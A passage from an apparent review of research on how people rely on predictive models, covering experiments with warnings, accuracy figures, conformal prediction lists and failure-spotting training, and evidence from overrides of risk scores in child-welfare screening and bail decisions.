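The benefit was clearest for two kinds of woodpecker that the system often confused. People could tell them apart on their own, did worse when they saw the system's answers, and recovered when they read a message about the confusion. Like the apartment buyers who could price an extra bathroom, they had the knowledge but did not use it until something made them doubt the model.

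Surprisingly, the messages did not help with the difficult reviews. The system was right on 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Because there were only two possible answers, participants could have been right on 80% of these reviews by always giving the opposite answer, but they evidently did not do this consistently. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the system, even when they knew it was probably wrong.

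The messages changed some decisions but had no significant effect on how much participants trusted the system or how helpful they found it, the reverse of what Anik and Bunt's participants reported. The study did not test how well people judge resemblance, because the researchers had already sorted the items into groups and attached the right message to each.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) used software to sort cases into groups. Their model predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. They built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about each person, to separate the cases the model got right from those it got wrong. People who ended up at the same point in the tree formed a group, and participants saw the model's accuracy for that group, labelled "accuracy for similar individuals".

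The 272 participants were in five groups, four of which saw the model's predictions for 40 cases. About 80% of these predictions were correct. Participants who worked without the model were right 78.0% of the time, and those who saw only its predictions were right 79.0% of the time. This rose to 81.5% for participants who also saw the model's accuracy for similar people, and to 82.5% for those who instead saw its confidence in each prediction. The last two groups did significantly better than the unaided group, but the researchers had recruited the unaided group separately, so this comparison is less reliable.

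The gain was small because participants relied on the accuracy figure both when it was helpful and when it was misleading, and these two larger effects partly cancelled out. The researchers had chosen the model's eight mistakes so that the figure was suitably low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. Compared with people who saw only predictions, participants who also saw the figure had 45% lower odds of following the wrong prediction when the figure was low and 88% higher odds when it was high.

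A percentage like this is only as reliable as the grouping behind it, and the tree was weak at predicting the model's mistakes. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, it identified 66% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It also grouped people by whichever questions happened to separate right from wrong predictions. Participants saw the percentage for a group but not the people in it, so they could not check whether those people were similar in ways that mattered.

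The method would be least reliable for cases unlike the training data, which are the ones a resemblance judgement is meant to identify. Like the bail model with age bands, a tree built from older defendants would group a 19-year-old with the 25-year-olds, but a judge might take "similar individuals" to mean other teenagers.

Behzad and colleagues' experiment does not show whether accuracy for similar people is a better guide than the model's confidence in such situations, because they chose cases in which both figures were above 80% or both were below it. A test on cases with one figure above 80% and the other below would be more informative, particularly with people from outside the training population.

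### Lists of possible answers

Conformal prediction usually produces longer lists of answers when a case is difficult for the model, so a clinician might treat a long list as a sign that a patient is unusual.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists on 600 online workers. Each worker labelled 16 pictures, choosing from 1,000 categories. Four pictures were like those in the training sample. The researchers made the other 12 out-of-distribution by adding heavy blur, frost or snow. Workers saw either no prediction, the model's single best label, its ten best labels, or a conformal list. The single label and the ten labels came with the model's confidence in each.

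For altered pictures that the model still found easy, the conformal list was the least useful of the three aids. Workers were right 79.5% of the time with it, 85.7% with ten labels and 89.6% with one. For altered pictures that the model found hard, the order changed:

| Altered pictures that were hard for the model | No prediction | One label | Ten labels | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter lists (30 labels on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
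| Longer lists (91 labels on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In the second row, workers did best with a conformal list or no help. The single label was right for only one in ten of these pictures, and the ten labels included the right answer for only two in ten. Both made workers less accurate than they were alone. The blur and snow were plain to see, so workers probably knew that the pictures were unusual, but the labels still misled them.

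The conformal lists did better because they were long enough to include the right answer for nine in ten of the hard pictures. Conformal prediction does not guarantee that rate for out-of-distribution cases. Zhang and colleagues found that the lists usually included the right answer for about 80% of altered pictures, but other alterations could lower that share much further. Workers might then trust a long list that left out the right answer, as they seem to have done with the ten labels.

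A user who saw a long list could also conclude that the model was unsure, but not whether the picture was unlike the training sample or simply difficult. The hard, unaltered pictures with longer lists had about 51 labels on average, more than the 30 for the first group of altered pictures in the table. The workers also did not value the conformal lists more highly. When asked what they would pay to use their display again, workers offered an average of $1.70 if it showed one label, $1.84 if it showed ten and $1.78 if it showed the conformal list.

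*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result from another randomised experiment. People were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same guaranteed chance of including the right answer. This suggests that varying a list's length with the model's uncertainty can itself help people. Zhang and colleagues' ten labels had no such guarantee, which may be one reason why the two experiments differ on easier pictures. For those pictures, a short list with confidence scores was already very likely to contain the answer.

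## Experiments that train people to recognise where a model fails

Warnings, similar cases and accuracy figures help only while they are on the screen. Training aims to give people a lasting ability to notice for themselves when a model is likely to be wrong. People might gain some of this ability from ordinary experience with the model, but experience improves judgement only under certain conditions.

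### When practice improves judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions are often right, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must provide observable signs that are consistently linked to what happens next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander can learn which signs come before a collapse, but a person who picks individual shares has hardly any such signs to learn. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people who have learned a false pattern can feel just as sure.

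The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" if they give people accurate feedback and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. *Educating Intuition* (2001) describes a doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the typhoid that seemed to confirm the hunches. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer later defined a kind environment as one in which the cases people learn from match the cases they will have to judge. By that definition, a clinician's experience is not fully kind, because it leaves out some kinds of patient. An unusual patient may be unlike both the patients the clinician has seen and the cases the model was trained on.

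Unusual cases have few features in common that people could learn to recognise. One patient may be unusual because of a rare disease and another because a laboratory reported a result in different units, and learning to spot one doesn't help much with the other. Unusual cases are also rare, so people get little practice with them. In the hospital where 20 of 1,000 patients are unusual, a clinician who treats a tenth of the patients will see about two unusual ones. If the model is wrong about 40% of such patients, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that it will be right about both and so reassure the clinician.

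The feedback is often poor as well. Judges get no feedback on the defendants they detain. A nurse who acts on a high risk score may prevent the patient from deteriorating, which makes a correct score look wrong.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, by Lu and Yin, reports three randomised experiments on how people rely on a model when they have little or no information about its performance. Participants' reliance depended on how often the model agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. This is sensible if their confident answers are usually right, but it fails when the person and the model make the same mistake, such as assuming that a trend among older defendants also holds for a 19-year-old.

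A training course can be easier to learn from than experience, because its designers can collect a model's failures in advance and show many of them in half an hour, each with the right answer. But they can only include failures that somebody has already found.

### Teaching people a model's weak regions

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search for such failures. Their method finds groups of similar cases where people would do better by changing how they use the AI, then describes each group in words and teaches people about it. In the main test, people had to say whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light.

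The method starts with data on both people and the AI. For the photographs, 25 participants answered first without help and then with the AI's answer available, and the software recorded whether they pressed a button to use it. The researchers could then compare the person's unaided answer and the AI's answer with the truth for each photograph. Using the AI is the better choice if its error is smaller than the person's, and otherwise the person should ignore it.

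The software next turns each photograph into a list of numbers with CLIP, the model of images and text that the InterNeg detector also uses. It adds the AI's advice to the list. A region has a centre c, a radius γ and a weight wⱼ for each number, and a case with the list e belongs to it if

√( Σⱼ (wⱼ(eⱼ − cⱼ))² ) < γ.

This resembles the nearest-neighbour distance, but here the software adjusts the weights, the centre and the radius to make the following gain as large as possible:

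G = Σ (error with people's present habits − error if they follow the rule),

where the sum covers all cases in the region and the rule is either "use the AI" or "ignore it". The measure of likeness thus depends on what affects errors, as the reply to Goodman required.

Suppose a region contains 100 photographs of motorways at night. The AI is wrong about 30 of them, while people alone are wrong about 15. If people use the AI's answer on a random half, they will make about 22.5 mistakes, so a rule to ignore it would prevent about 7.5 of them. If they already ignored the AI on such photographs, the rule would prevent none, and the software would look for another region. A region where the AI does badly but people do even worse would get the rule "use the AI". The software adds regions one at a time. It limits how large or small a region can be and penalises regions in which too few cases share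 the same best action.

A language model, GPT-3.5, then drafts a description of each region from captions for 15 cases inside it and 5 outside. The description should fit only the cases inside. The software finds the outside case that fits the draft best and the inside case that fits it worst, and adds both to the examples. GPT-3.5 then writes a new draft. For one region of empty motorways at night, the first draft did not mention that the roads were empty, because captions list the cars in a picture but not their absence. The software added a busy city street as a counterexample, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested road.

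Each region becomes a short lesson. The learner judges one photograph from the region while seeing the AI's answer, then finds out whether each answer was right. The lesson then shows the description, the rule, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and a gallery of more examples. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

For the main test, Mozannar and colleagues recruited groups of 50 online workers, who judged 20 photographs in each condition they took part in. In a second task, participants answered multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw a recommendation beside the AI's answer, giving the rule and description for the current case.

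| Percentage of correct answers | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with the AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| With the AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| With the AI, after lessons, with recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| With the AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trained participants did better than either people or the AI alone, and took about two seconds less per photograph than untrained participants. The researchers calculated that following the rules for ten regions exactly would have produced about 82% correct answers, which left little room for a larger gain.

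It is less clear that the regions caused the improvement. Another group received simpler lessons, with examples and feedback but no descriptions, based on regions from an older method. This group scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this to suggest that familiarity with the task did not explain the whole gain. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Practice with feedback may account for a good part of the benefit.

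All participants, including those who had no lessons, had read a summary of the AI that covered its training data and the groups of cases on which its accuracy was unusual. Those who then used the AI without lessons were still no more accurate than people working alone. So the lessons seem to have added something that the written summary didn't.

On the multiple-choice questions, the lessons had no effect. The researchers attribute this to the large gap in ability between people and the AI, and to GPT-3.5's convincing one-sentence explanations. People knew the answer about half the time and the AI was right on nearly three questions out of four, so there were few regions in which people should have ignored it. The regions may also have been hard to put into words. One description covered questions on "different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", which is too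 broad to help anyone recognise another question from that region. Recommendations without lessons lowered accuracy by about five points, but this was not significant after correction.

### Practice in child-maltreatment screening

Lessons about traffic lights are easy to write because the questions have right answers. By contrast, call screeners at child welfare agencies, who decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate, may never learn whether they chose well. Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a statistical risk score to help them since 2016. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that interviews there showed workers had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it.

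*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised online experiment on this kind of decision. Participants with no experience of screening practised on a series of cases with AI predictions, faster than real work allows and with nothing at stake. With practice, they came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. Their written reasons suggest that they used the narrative part of each case, which the model did not have, to decide when to rely on its prediction.

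Kawakami and colleagues call this skill critical use, the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that only the person has. They chose it because comparing each decision with a recorded outcome can be misleading here, since the outcome a model predicts may not be what the worker is trying to achieve. For example, a screener wants to know whether a child needs help now, but the Allegheny tool estimates the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years.

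That is a good reason to look for another standard, but experienced workers can be wrong too. Suppose experienced screeners discount a high score whenever the report comes from a former partner, because they suspect malice. Novices who read the same narratives may well learn to do the same. If reports from former partners are true as often as other reports, practice will have taught the novices the experts' mistake. Kahneman and Klein's conditions give some reason to worry about this, since screeners who set a report aside usually get no feedback on it. Researchers can use agencies' records of overrides to test whether experienced workers' disagreements with the model are justified, at least where outcomes are available.

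The narratives also gave participants information about the family that the model lacked, comparable to the nurse's discovery that a patient lives alone. Participants could therefore have become better at using such information without becoming better at judging whether the model's training sample covered the case.

### Short lessons on machine learning

People could take one general lesson and apply it to many models, instead of practising on each tool. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions*, gave laypeople short tutorials before they made decisions with a model's help. The tutorials differed in whether they were interactive and whether they covered machine learning in general or the specific model. The test included in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases.

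The tutorials helped only some people. Among participants who were good at the task, those given an interactive tutorial about the specific model relied on it less where they could outperform it. Participants who were poor at the task relied on the model just as much with any tutorial as with none. That may have been reasonable, since people with no better way to judge a case gain little by rejecting a prediction that is probably right.

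An earlier experiment by Chiang and Yin, *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), dealt more directly with covariate shift. Participants relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases than for in-distribution ones, when they should have relied on it less if its accuracy was lower there. Making them aware that a model can perform differently on different data reduced this over-reliance. Letting them see charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help, although they could have used these to work out where the model might do worse.

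People who know how models work don't always act on that knowledge. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task alone, when the display showed that the system had very low confidence, and when they had the expertise to understand that information.

A lesson can also make people ignore more of a model's correct suggestions. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some secondary-school students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students followed about half of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce that share, but students who had read it ignored more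 of the correct suggestions than those who had not.

The people who benefited from Chiang and Yin's tutorials were already good at the task, so it might make more sense to teach the task. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes two field experiments on diagnosing lung cancer from scans. In the first, 336 medical trainees attended a one-hour lecture. Half then took a workshop in which an AI system outlined each nodule and estimated the chance that it was malignant, while the other half studied the same cases without the AI. In each half, only some trainees had the AI's help in the later test, which separates what trainees learned from the AI from the help it gave them during the test. Training with the AI improved their diagnoses.

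Better diagnosticians should catch more of an AI system's mistakes, but trainees who learned from the system may look for the same features it uses. If its training data included no examples of a rare tumour, they could be as likely as the system to miss it.

### The debugging exercise

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to teach people a critical attitude by having them look for an AI system's errors. The 234 participants read hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. For each review, they gave their own answer, then saw the AI's advice with the ten most influential words highlighted, and could change their answer. They judged ten reviews before the exercise and ten after it. The AI was right about eight of the ten reviews in each set, but participants did not know this.

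In between, three of the four groups "debugged" the AI on eight further reviews. They corrected the highlighting where it seemed wrong, stated whether the advice was correct, and then learned what they had missed. The advice was wrong for four of the reviews, and the highlighted words were helpful for two of those four and two of the others. The three groups saw the reviews in different orders. The fourth group judged the same reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

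The exercise did not help participants rely on the AI more appropriately. Across the three debugging groups, accuracy fell significantly, from 67% to 63%. When the AI was right and a participant's first answer was wrong, participants switched 30% of the time, down from 38%. They also kept a right first answer less often when the AI was wrong, 61% of the time compared with 64% before. If they had simply become more sceptical of the AI, they should have kept their right answers more often. However, the changes in how often participants switched or kept their answers were not statistically significant.

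He and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses made participants underestimate it. The group that saw the worst advice first had the clearest fall in switching to the AI's advice, from 39% to 29% of initial disagreements. But the changes from the first set of reviews to the second did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the one that did no debugging. Tiredness could also explain part of the decline, since participants took about 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30.

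The lesson may have been wrong for these participants anyway, because they needed to learn when to trust the AI more. Before the lesson, they thought on average that it had judged 5.8 of the ten reviews correctly, when it had judged eight correctly. A dissertation that includes this experiment, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), concludes that people can rely on an AI too much when they misjudge its competence and too little when they misjudge their own. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) reports a similar result from a task in which people looked for stalled blood vessels in videos. Users who had received feedback after every decision rated the AI's performance below their own.

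Any course on failures has to contain more of them than ordinary use does, or learners would hardly see any. This can distort what they learn. Suppose that exaggerated praise appears in 80% of the reviews on which the AI is wrong and 20% of those on which it is right. In a course where half the advice is wrong, advice on a review with exaggerated praise is wrong 80% of the time. In ordinary use, where a fifth of the advice is wrong, the figure is

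(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

The sign is still useful because it raises the chance of an error from 20% to 50%. But a learner who applies the rate from the course will reject the AI's advice too often. A course could correct this by stating how often the AI is wrong in ordinary use, or by ending with a realistic mixture of cases.

### Known weak regions and unfamiliar cases

The evidence gives some support to teaching people a specific weakness of an AI system, such as doing badly on motorways at night. This is different from teaching them to notice any photograph unlike those the system was trained on. Mozannar and colleagues' lessons improved decisions about traffic lights. Cabrera and colleagues' messages about two confusing woodpeckers also helped, although they appeared beside each picture, so people did not have to remember them. In both cases the weakness was easy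 to describe and people could do the task without the AI. This was mostly not true of the multiple-choice questions.

The lessons in Mozannar and colleagues' method cover only cases inside its regions. The researchers assume that people will treat other cases as they did before the lessons. The test photographs came from the same collection as those used to find the regions, so the experiment shows at most that the gain extends to other photographs of the same kinds. If developers had applied the method to the bail model using only records of defendants aged 25 or over, no region could have covered the 19-year-old. A hospital would also have to repeat the process after each update to its model, because clinicians could otherwise keep distrusting the model where it has improved.

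The evidence that people have a general ability to recognise unfamiliar cases is much weaker. The closest evidence comes from Chiang and Yin's awareness message, which reduced over-reliance on the model for out-of-distribution cases without listing the model's weaknesses. But people can rely less on a model for such cases because they have become warier of it in general. Puppart and Aru's students, for example, became warier of correct suggestions. To rule this out, an experiment would have to check that people still accept the model's correct predictions on familiar cases.

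Such an experiment would also have to test people on a kind of failure that the course left out. For example, researchers could teach people that a model fails on young defendants and on defendants from another county, then include defendants with extraordinarily long records in the test. Guided comparison helped students apply a bargaining strategy to a new negotiation, but their examples shared a solution. A teenager and a man with thirty arrests are alike only in that the training sample included no one like them. People could learn to look for that only if the course also taught them what the sample contained.

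Few experiments measure what people can still do after the help is removed. One that does is a trial with 480 vocational students in Chongqing, which Xiong (2026) registered in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*. In four weekly 45-minute sessions, some classes learned a procedure for making career decisions, which included reviewing the evidence, comparing alternatives and updating the decision. The prompts for each step were gradually removed. Students who had trained with AI, with or without the procedure, later received the same ten pieces of AI advice. Some of the advice was sound, and the rest contained factual errors, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or lacked necessary information. To score on a piece of advice, a student had to respond to it suitably, reach a fitting judgement and explain that judgement adequately.

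Xiong registered the trial only after it had ended, and the registration gives no results. According to the registration, 114 of the 120 students who learned the procedure with AI completed the ten items, compared with 103 of the 120 who used AI without the procedure. If weaker students were more likely to drop out, the comparison would understate the procedure's benefit. The trial also concerns faults in advice that a careful reader could often find in the text, whereas a score for a 19-year-old contains no such fault. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI Advice?* (2026), a review of recent experiments, argues that research on reliance has largely neglected realistic decisions.

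## What records of overrides show

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl gives the example of a man with a broken leg. A formula predicts from the man's habits that he will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

The broken leg justifies an override, a decision that departs from a model's recommendation. Broken legs are rare, so the data behind the formula would have included few or none. A broken leg is also easy to verify, and its effect on cinema visits is obvious and nearly certain. The person who overrides has noticed that this week differs from the weeks in the data in a way that changes the outcome.

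Most facts that a formula leaves out are much weaker evidence than a broken leg. Suppose a formula gives each of 1,000 men a 90% chance of going to the cinema. Five have broken legs and stay home, so an observer who overrides the formula for them corrects five mistakes. The observer also notices that 50 other men look tired. Tiredness lowers their chance of going to 70%, so if the observer predicts that all 50 will stay home, 15 will do so and 35 will go anyway. In total, the observer has corrected 20 of the formula's mistakes and added 35 new ones. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a new fact justifies reversing a yes-or-no prediction only if it moves the probability past 50%.

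Meehl expected people to see too many exceptions to a formula, which he called "broken legs". Dawes, Faust and Meehl repeated the warning in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), a review of comparisons between experts and formulas. Clinicians who were free to depart from a formula apparently overturned more of its correct conclusions than its wrong ones. The three psychologists thought that clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it less often, but nobody had tested this properly.

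Their pessimism is plausible, since people can always find a feature that the formula ignores and often get no feedback on whether it mattered. Researchers can use records of real decisions to check whether professionals do better when the stakes are high.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Two models score each child in a case from 1 to 20. One estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home, and the other estimates the chance of another call about the child. Workers see the highest score that any child in the case receives from either model. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a mandatory investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close it.

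After the tool's launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero. As a result, the software had calculated some scores as if, for example, a family had less history with the agency than it really had. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores displayed. Most were the same or very close, but some were far apart.

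The fault created a natural experiment because it showed workers wrong scores for reasons unrelated to how they judged the calls. No agency could ethically do this on purpose. The researchers could compare cases with the same displayed score but different correct scores. Workers who relied only on the displayed score would have investigated both kinds of case equally often.

Workers did not simply follow the displayed score. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low, but about 30% of the other cases in that range. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever the display showed, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

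Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the label. Below the highest scores, they treated cases scored too high much like correctly scored ones.

The results of the investigations suggest that the workers had good reasons for resisting the low scores. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the agency later provided services in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

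These results do not show that workers recognised wrong scores. They may have given every score limited weight and relied mainly on the call and the family's records. A worker who never looked at the display would also have investigated high-risk families more often than low-risk ones with the same displayed score. But workers didn't ignore the scores altogether. Among cases with a correct removal score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it, while the share of all calls investigated stayed at about 45%.

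The fault also made the mistakes unusually easy to resist. It replaced values with zeros, so it could affect only families with something in their records, and workers could still open those records and see the correct information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and the workers' experience of making the same decisions before the tool existed both helped. They do not know whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

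A worker who sees four earlier reports in a family's file can doubt a low score without knowing anything about the training sample. The hotline case is therefore good evidence that professionals can resist a score based on wrong facts when they have the right ones, but much weaker evidence about how well they can judge whether a family resembles the training cases. If the facts are correct but the family is unlike any in the training sample, nothing in the file will contradict the score.

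### Outcomes that nobody observes

It is often impossible to check whether an override was right. When a judge detains a defendant whom a formula recommended releasing, for example, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released. The hotline's figures on services have the same gap, because they cover only the families that workers chose to investigate.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It would be easy to solve if the people with missing outcomes were otherwise like the people with known ones. A researcher could then match each detained defendant with released defendants of the same age and criminal record, and use what the released defendants did to estimate what the detained one would have done.

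Matching fails when the judge knows something that the records leave out. Suppose 200 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 100 who have a stable home and a job waiting, and 10% of them are arrested again. The judge detains the other 100, of whom 30% would have been arrested again if released. A researcher who sees only the records will assume the detained defendants also had a 10% risk and conclude the judge detained them for no good reason. The better the judge is at using unrecorded facts, the more misleading this comparison becomes.

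### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided part of the problem by using a randomised trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime, and commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw the recommendation in each case.

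The judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, and demanding cash bail from someone who would not have done so. Court records reveal the first kind but not the second. Randomisation makes it possible to measure how the recommendation changes the second kind too. With groups of equal size, about the same number of people, N, would stay out of trouble if released, whether or not the judge sees the recommendation. If the judge releases R of them, the number who face unnecessary bail is

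U = N − R.

Nobody knows N, but it cancels out when the researchers compare the group with the recommendation (1) and the group without it (0):

U₁ − U₀ = R₀ − R₁.

If the judge correctly releases 600 people without the recommendation and 620 with it, the recommendation has prevented 20 cases of unnecessary bail, whatever N is. This calculation is valid only if the recommendation affects defendants' behaviour solely through the judge's decision, so the trial kept defendants from knowing whether the judge had seen it.

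An earlier version by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gives the number of cases in which the judge and the formula disagreed:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and formula agreed | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Formula recommended cash bail, judge released | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Formula recommended release, judge set cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
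| All cases | 943 | 948 |

When the judge had not seen the formula's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in 30% of cases, so these were not overrides in the usual sense. Seeing the recommendation changed some decisions, but the judge still rejected it in 24.5% of cases.

Seeing the formula's recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate at predicting new crimes. To see whether the judge was overriding the formula correctly, Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where it recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended release, and again found no clear improvement. The best rule they found for choosing when to show the recommendation lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

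The trial had no group in which the formula alone determined bail, but the results put limits on how well it could have done. In the group where the judge did not see the recommendation, following it would have meant cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released. Court records show which of them committed new crimes, and the rest would have faced unnecessary bail. The formula would also have released 89 people from whom the judge demanded cash bail. Nobody knows how they would have behaved if released, so the formula would have spared at most 89 people unnecessary bail. Using this kind of reasoning with a more precise statistical method, the researchers found that the formula alone would have produced more unnecessary bail than the judge did.

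Whether that makes the judge better depends on how one weighs the two mistakes. The judge's own decisions were clearly preferable if one case of unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that led to a new crime. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. The results are interim and cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

Much of the disagreement may come from how often the judge and the formula chose cash bail, rather than from whether the formula suited a particular defendant. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, while the judge set it in 25%. The two could have ranked defendants in a similar order and still differed on many of them, like the chemists who approved very different shares of the same molecules.

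### Judges who do better than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares the bail decisions of many judges with those of an algorithm, to see how much judges differ in their ability to override well, which a trial in one county can't show. Because the outcomes detained defendants would have had if released are missing, the study relies on cases being assigned to judges nearly at random. If judges see similar defendants on average but some release more of them, the lenient judges' results give evidence about the kinds of people stricter judges detain.

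Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges seemed more likely than the others to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. The evidence is only suggestive, but it fits both halves of Meehl's argument. Some judges find real broken legs, while many more react to whatever is most striking about a case, as Tversky's contrast model would suggest.

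The Dane County results do not contradict these findings. The formula there did worse than the judge mainly because it was stricter, and the judge's overrides were not clearly good. Together, the two studies suggest that a court should not evaluate its tool, or its judges' discretion, by an average. If one judge in ten overrides well, an average across all ten will make overrides look harmful, but banning overrides would also remove the good ones.

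Good judges are hard to identify from their records, even when every outcome is known. A court that looked at only 50 overrides per judge could easily mistake luck for skill, because a judge whose overrides are no better than coin tosses has about a one in ten chance of being right in at least 30 of them.

### Overrides for other reasons

A person can fully believe a prediction and still override the recommendation, though overrides are often treated as a sign of distrust. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that hotline workers have to consider not only risk but also what the caller said, whether the agency has recently investigated the family, and how many investigations it can carry out. For example, a worker might close a case with a score of 19 because a colleague visited the family last week, without judging that the family is unlike the training cases.

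Values can have the same effect. A judge who thinks cash bail is unfair to poor defendants will reject many recommendations to impose it, however accurate the risk scores are. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland in which human errors had made some recommendations wrong. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. If they had just been good at spotting errors, they should have resisted both.

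Overrides can also reflect prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, which found that judges overrode the tool's low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Some judges may have had relevant information about particular defendants. These overrides were one reason the gap in detention between the two groups grew after judges began using the tool. At the hotline, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers were less willing to follow the mandatory label for one race than for the other.

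Of the reasons for overriding a model, private information is the hardest to separate from a judgement about resemblance. Like the nurse who learns that a patient lives alone, the best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study may be good at finding useful facts about defendants while knowing nothing about the cases used to train the algorithm.

Counting overrides can also miss resemblance judgements. A judge may ignore a score because a 19-year-old is younger than anyone in the training sample, but still reach the recommended decision on other evidence. The record will then show agreement. In the Dane County trial, the judge rejected 232 recommendations and accepted 716, but we can't tell from these counts how often the judge thought the formula did not apply. To study that, researchers would need to record each decision and, before the outcome is known, whether the judge thought the formula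 applied.

### A follow-up calculator used for treatment

An override is recorded, but if nobody notices that a tool is unsuitable, the records contain only a prediction and a matching decision.

This could happen with INFLUENCE, a Dutch breast-cancer calculator meant to help patients and doctors decide how often to schedule check-ups in the five years after surgery. People have used it to choose a first treatment, and according to Mingels and colleagues, this led to inadequate recommendations.

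The evidence for harm is weak. Mingels and colleagues cite *A scoping review of interactive and personalized web-based clinical tools to support treatment decisions in breast cancer* (Zhao, Larbi and colleagues, 2022) for this use. It reviewed published articles on 21 online tools and did not follow patients. It may show that researchers mistook INFLUENCE for a treatment tool, but not that any patient received the wrong treatment as a result.

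Comparing the patient with the training sample would not have prevented this mistake. *The INFLUENCE 3.0 model* (Van Maaren, Hueting and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the calculator, built from the records of 59,785 women who had surgery for breast cancer. A new patient could match thousands of them in age and type of tumour. The predictions are accurate on average, with predicted and actual risks differing by less than one percentage point. A doctor who checked only these things would find no reason to distrust the calculator.

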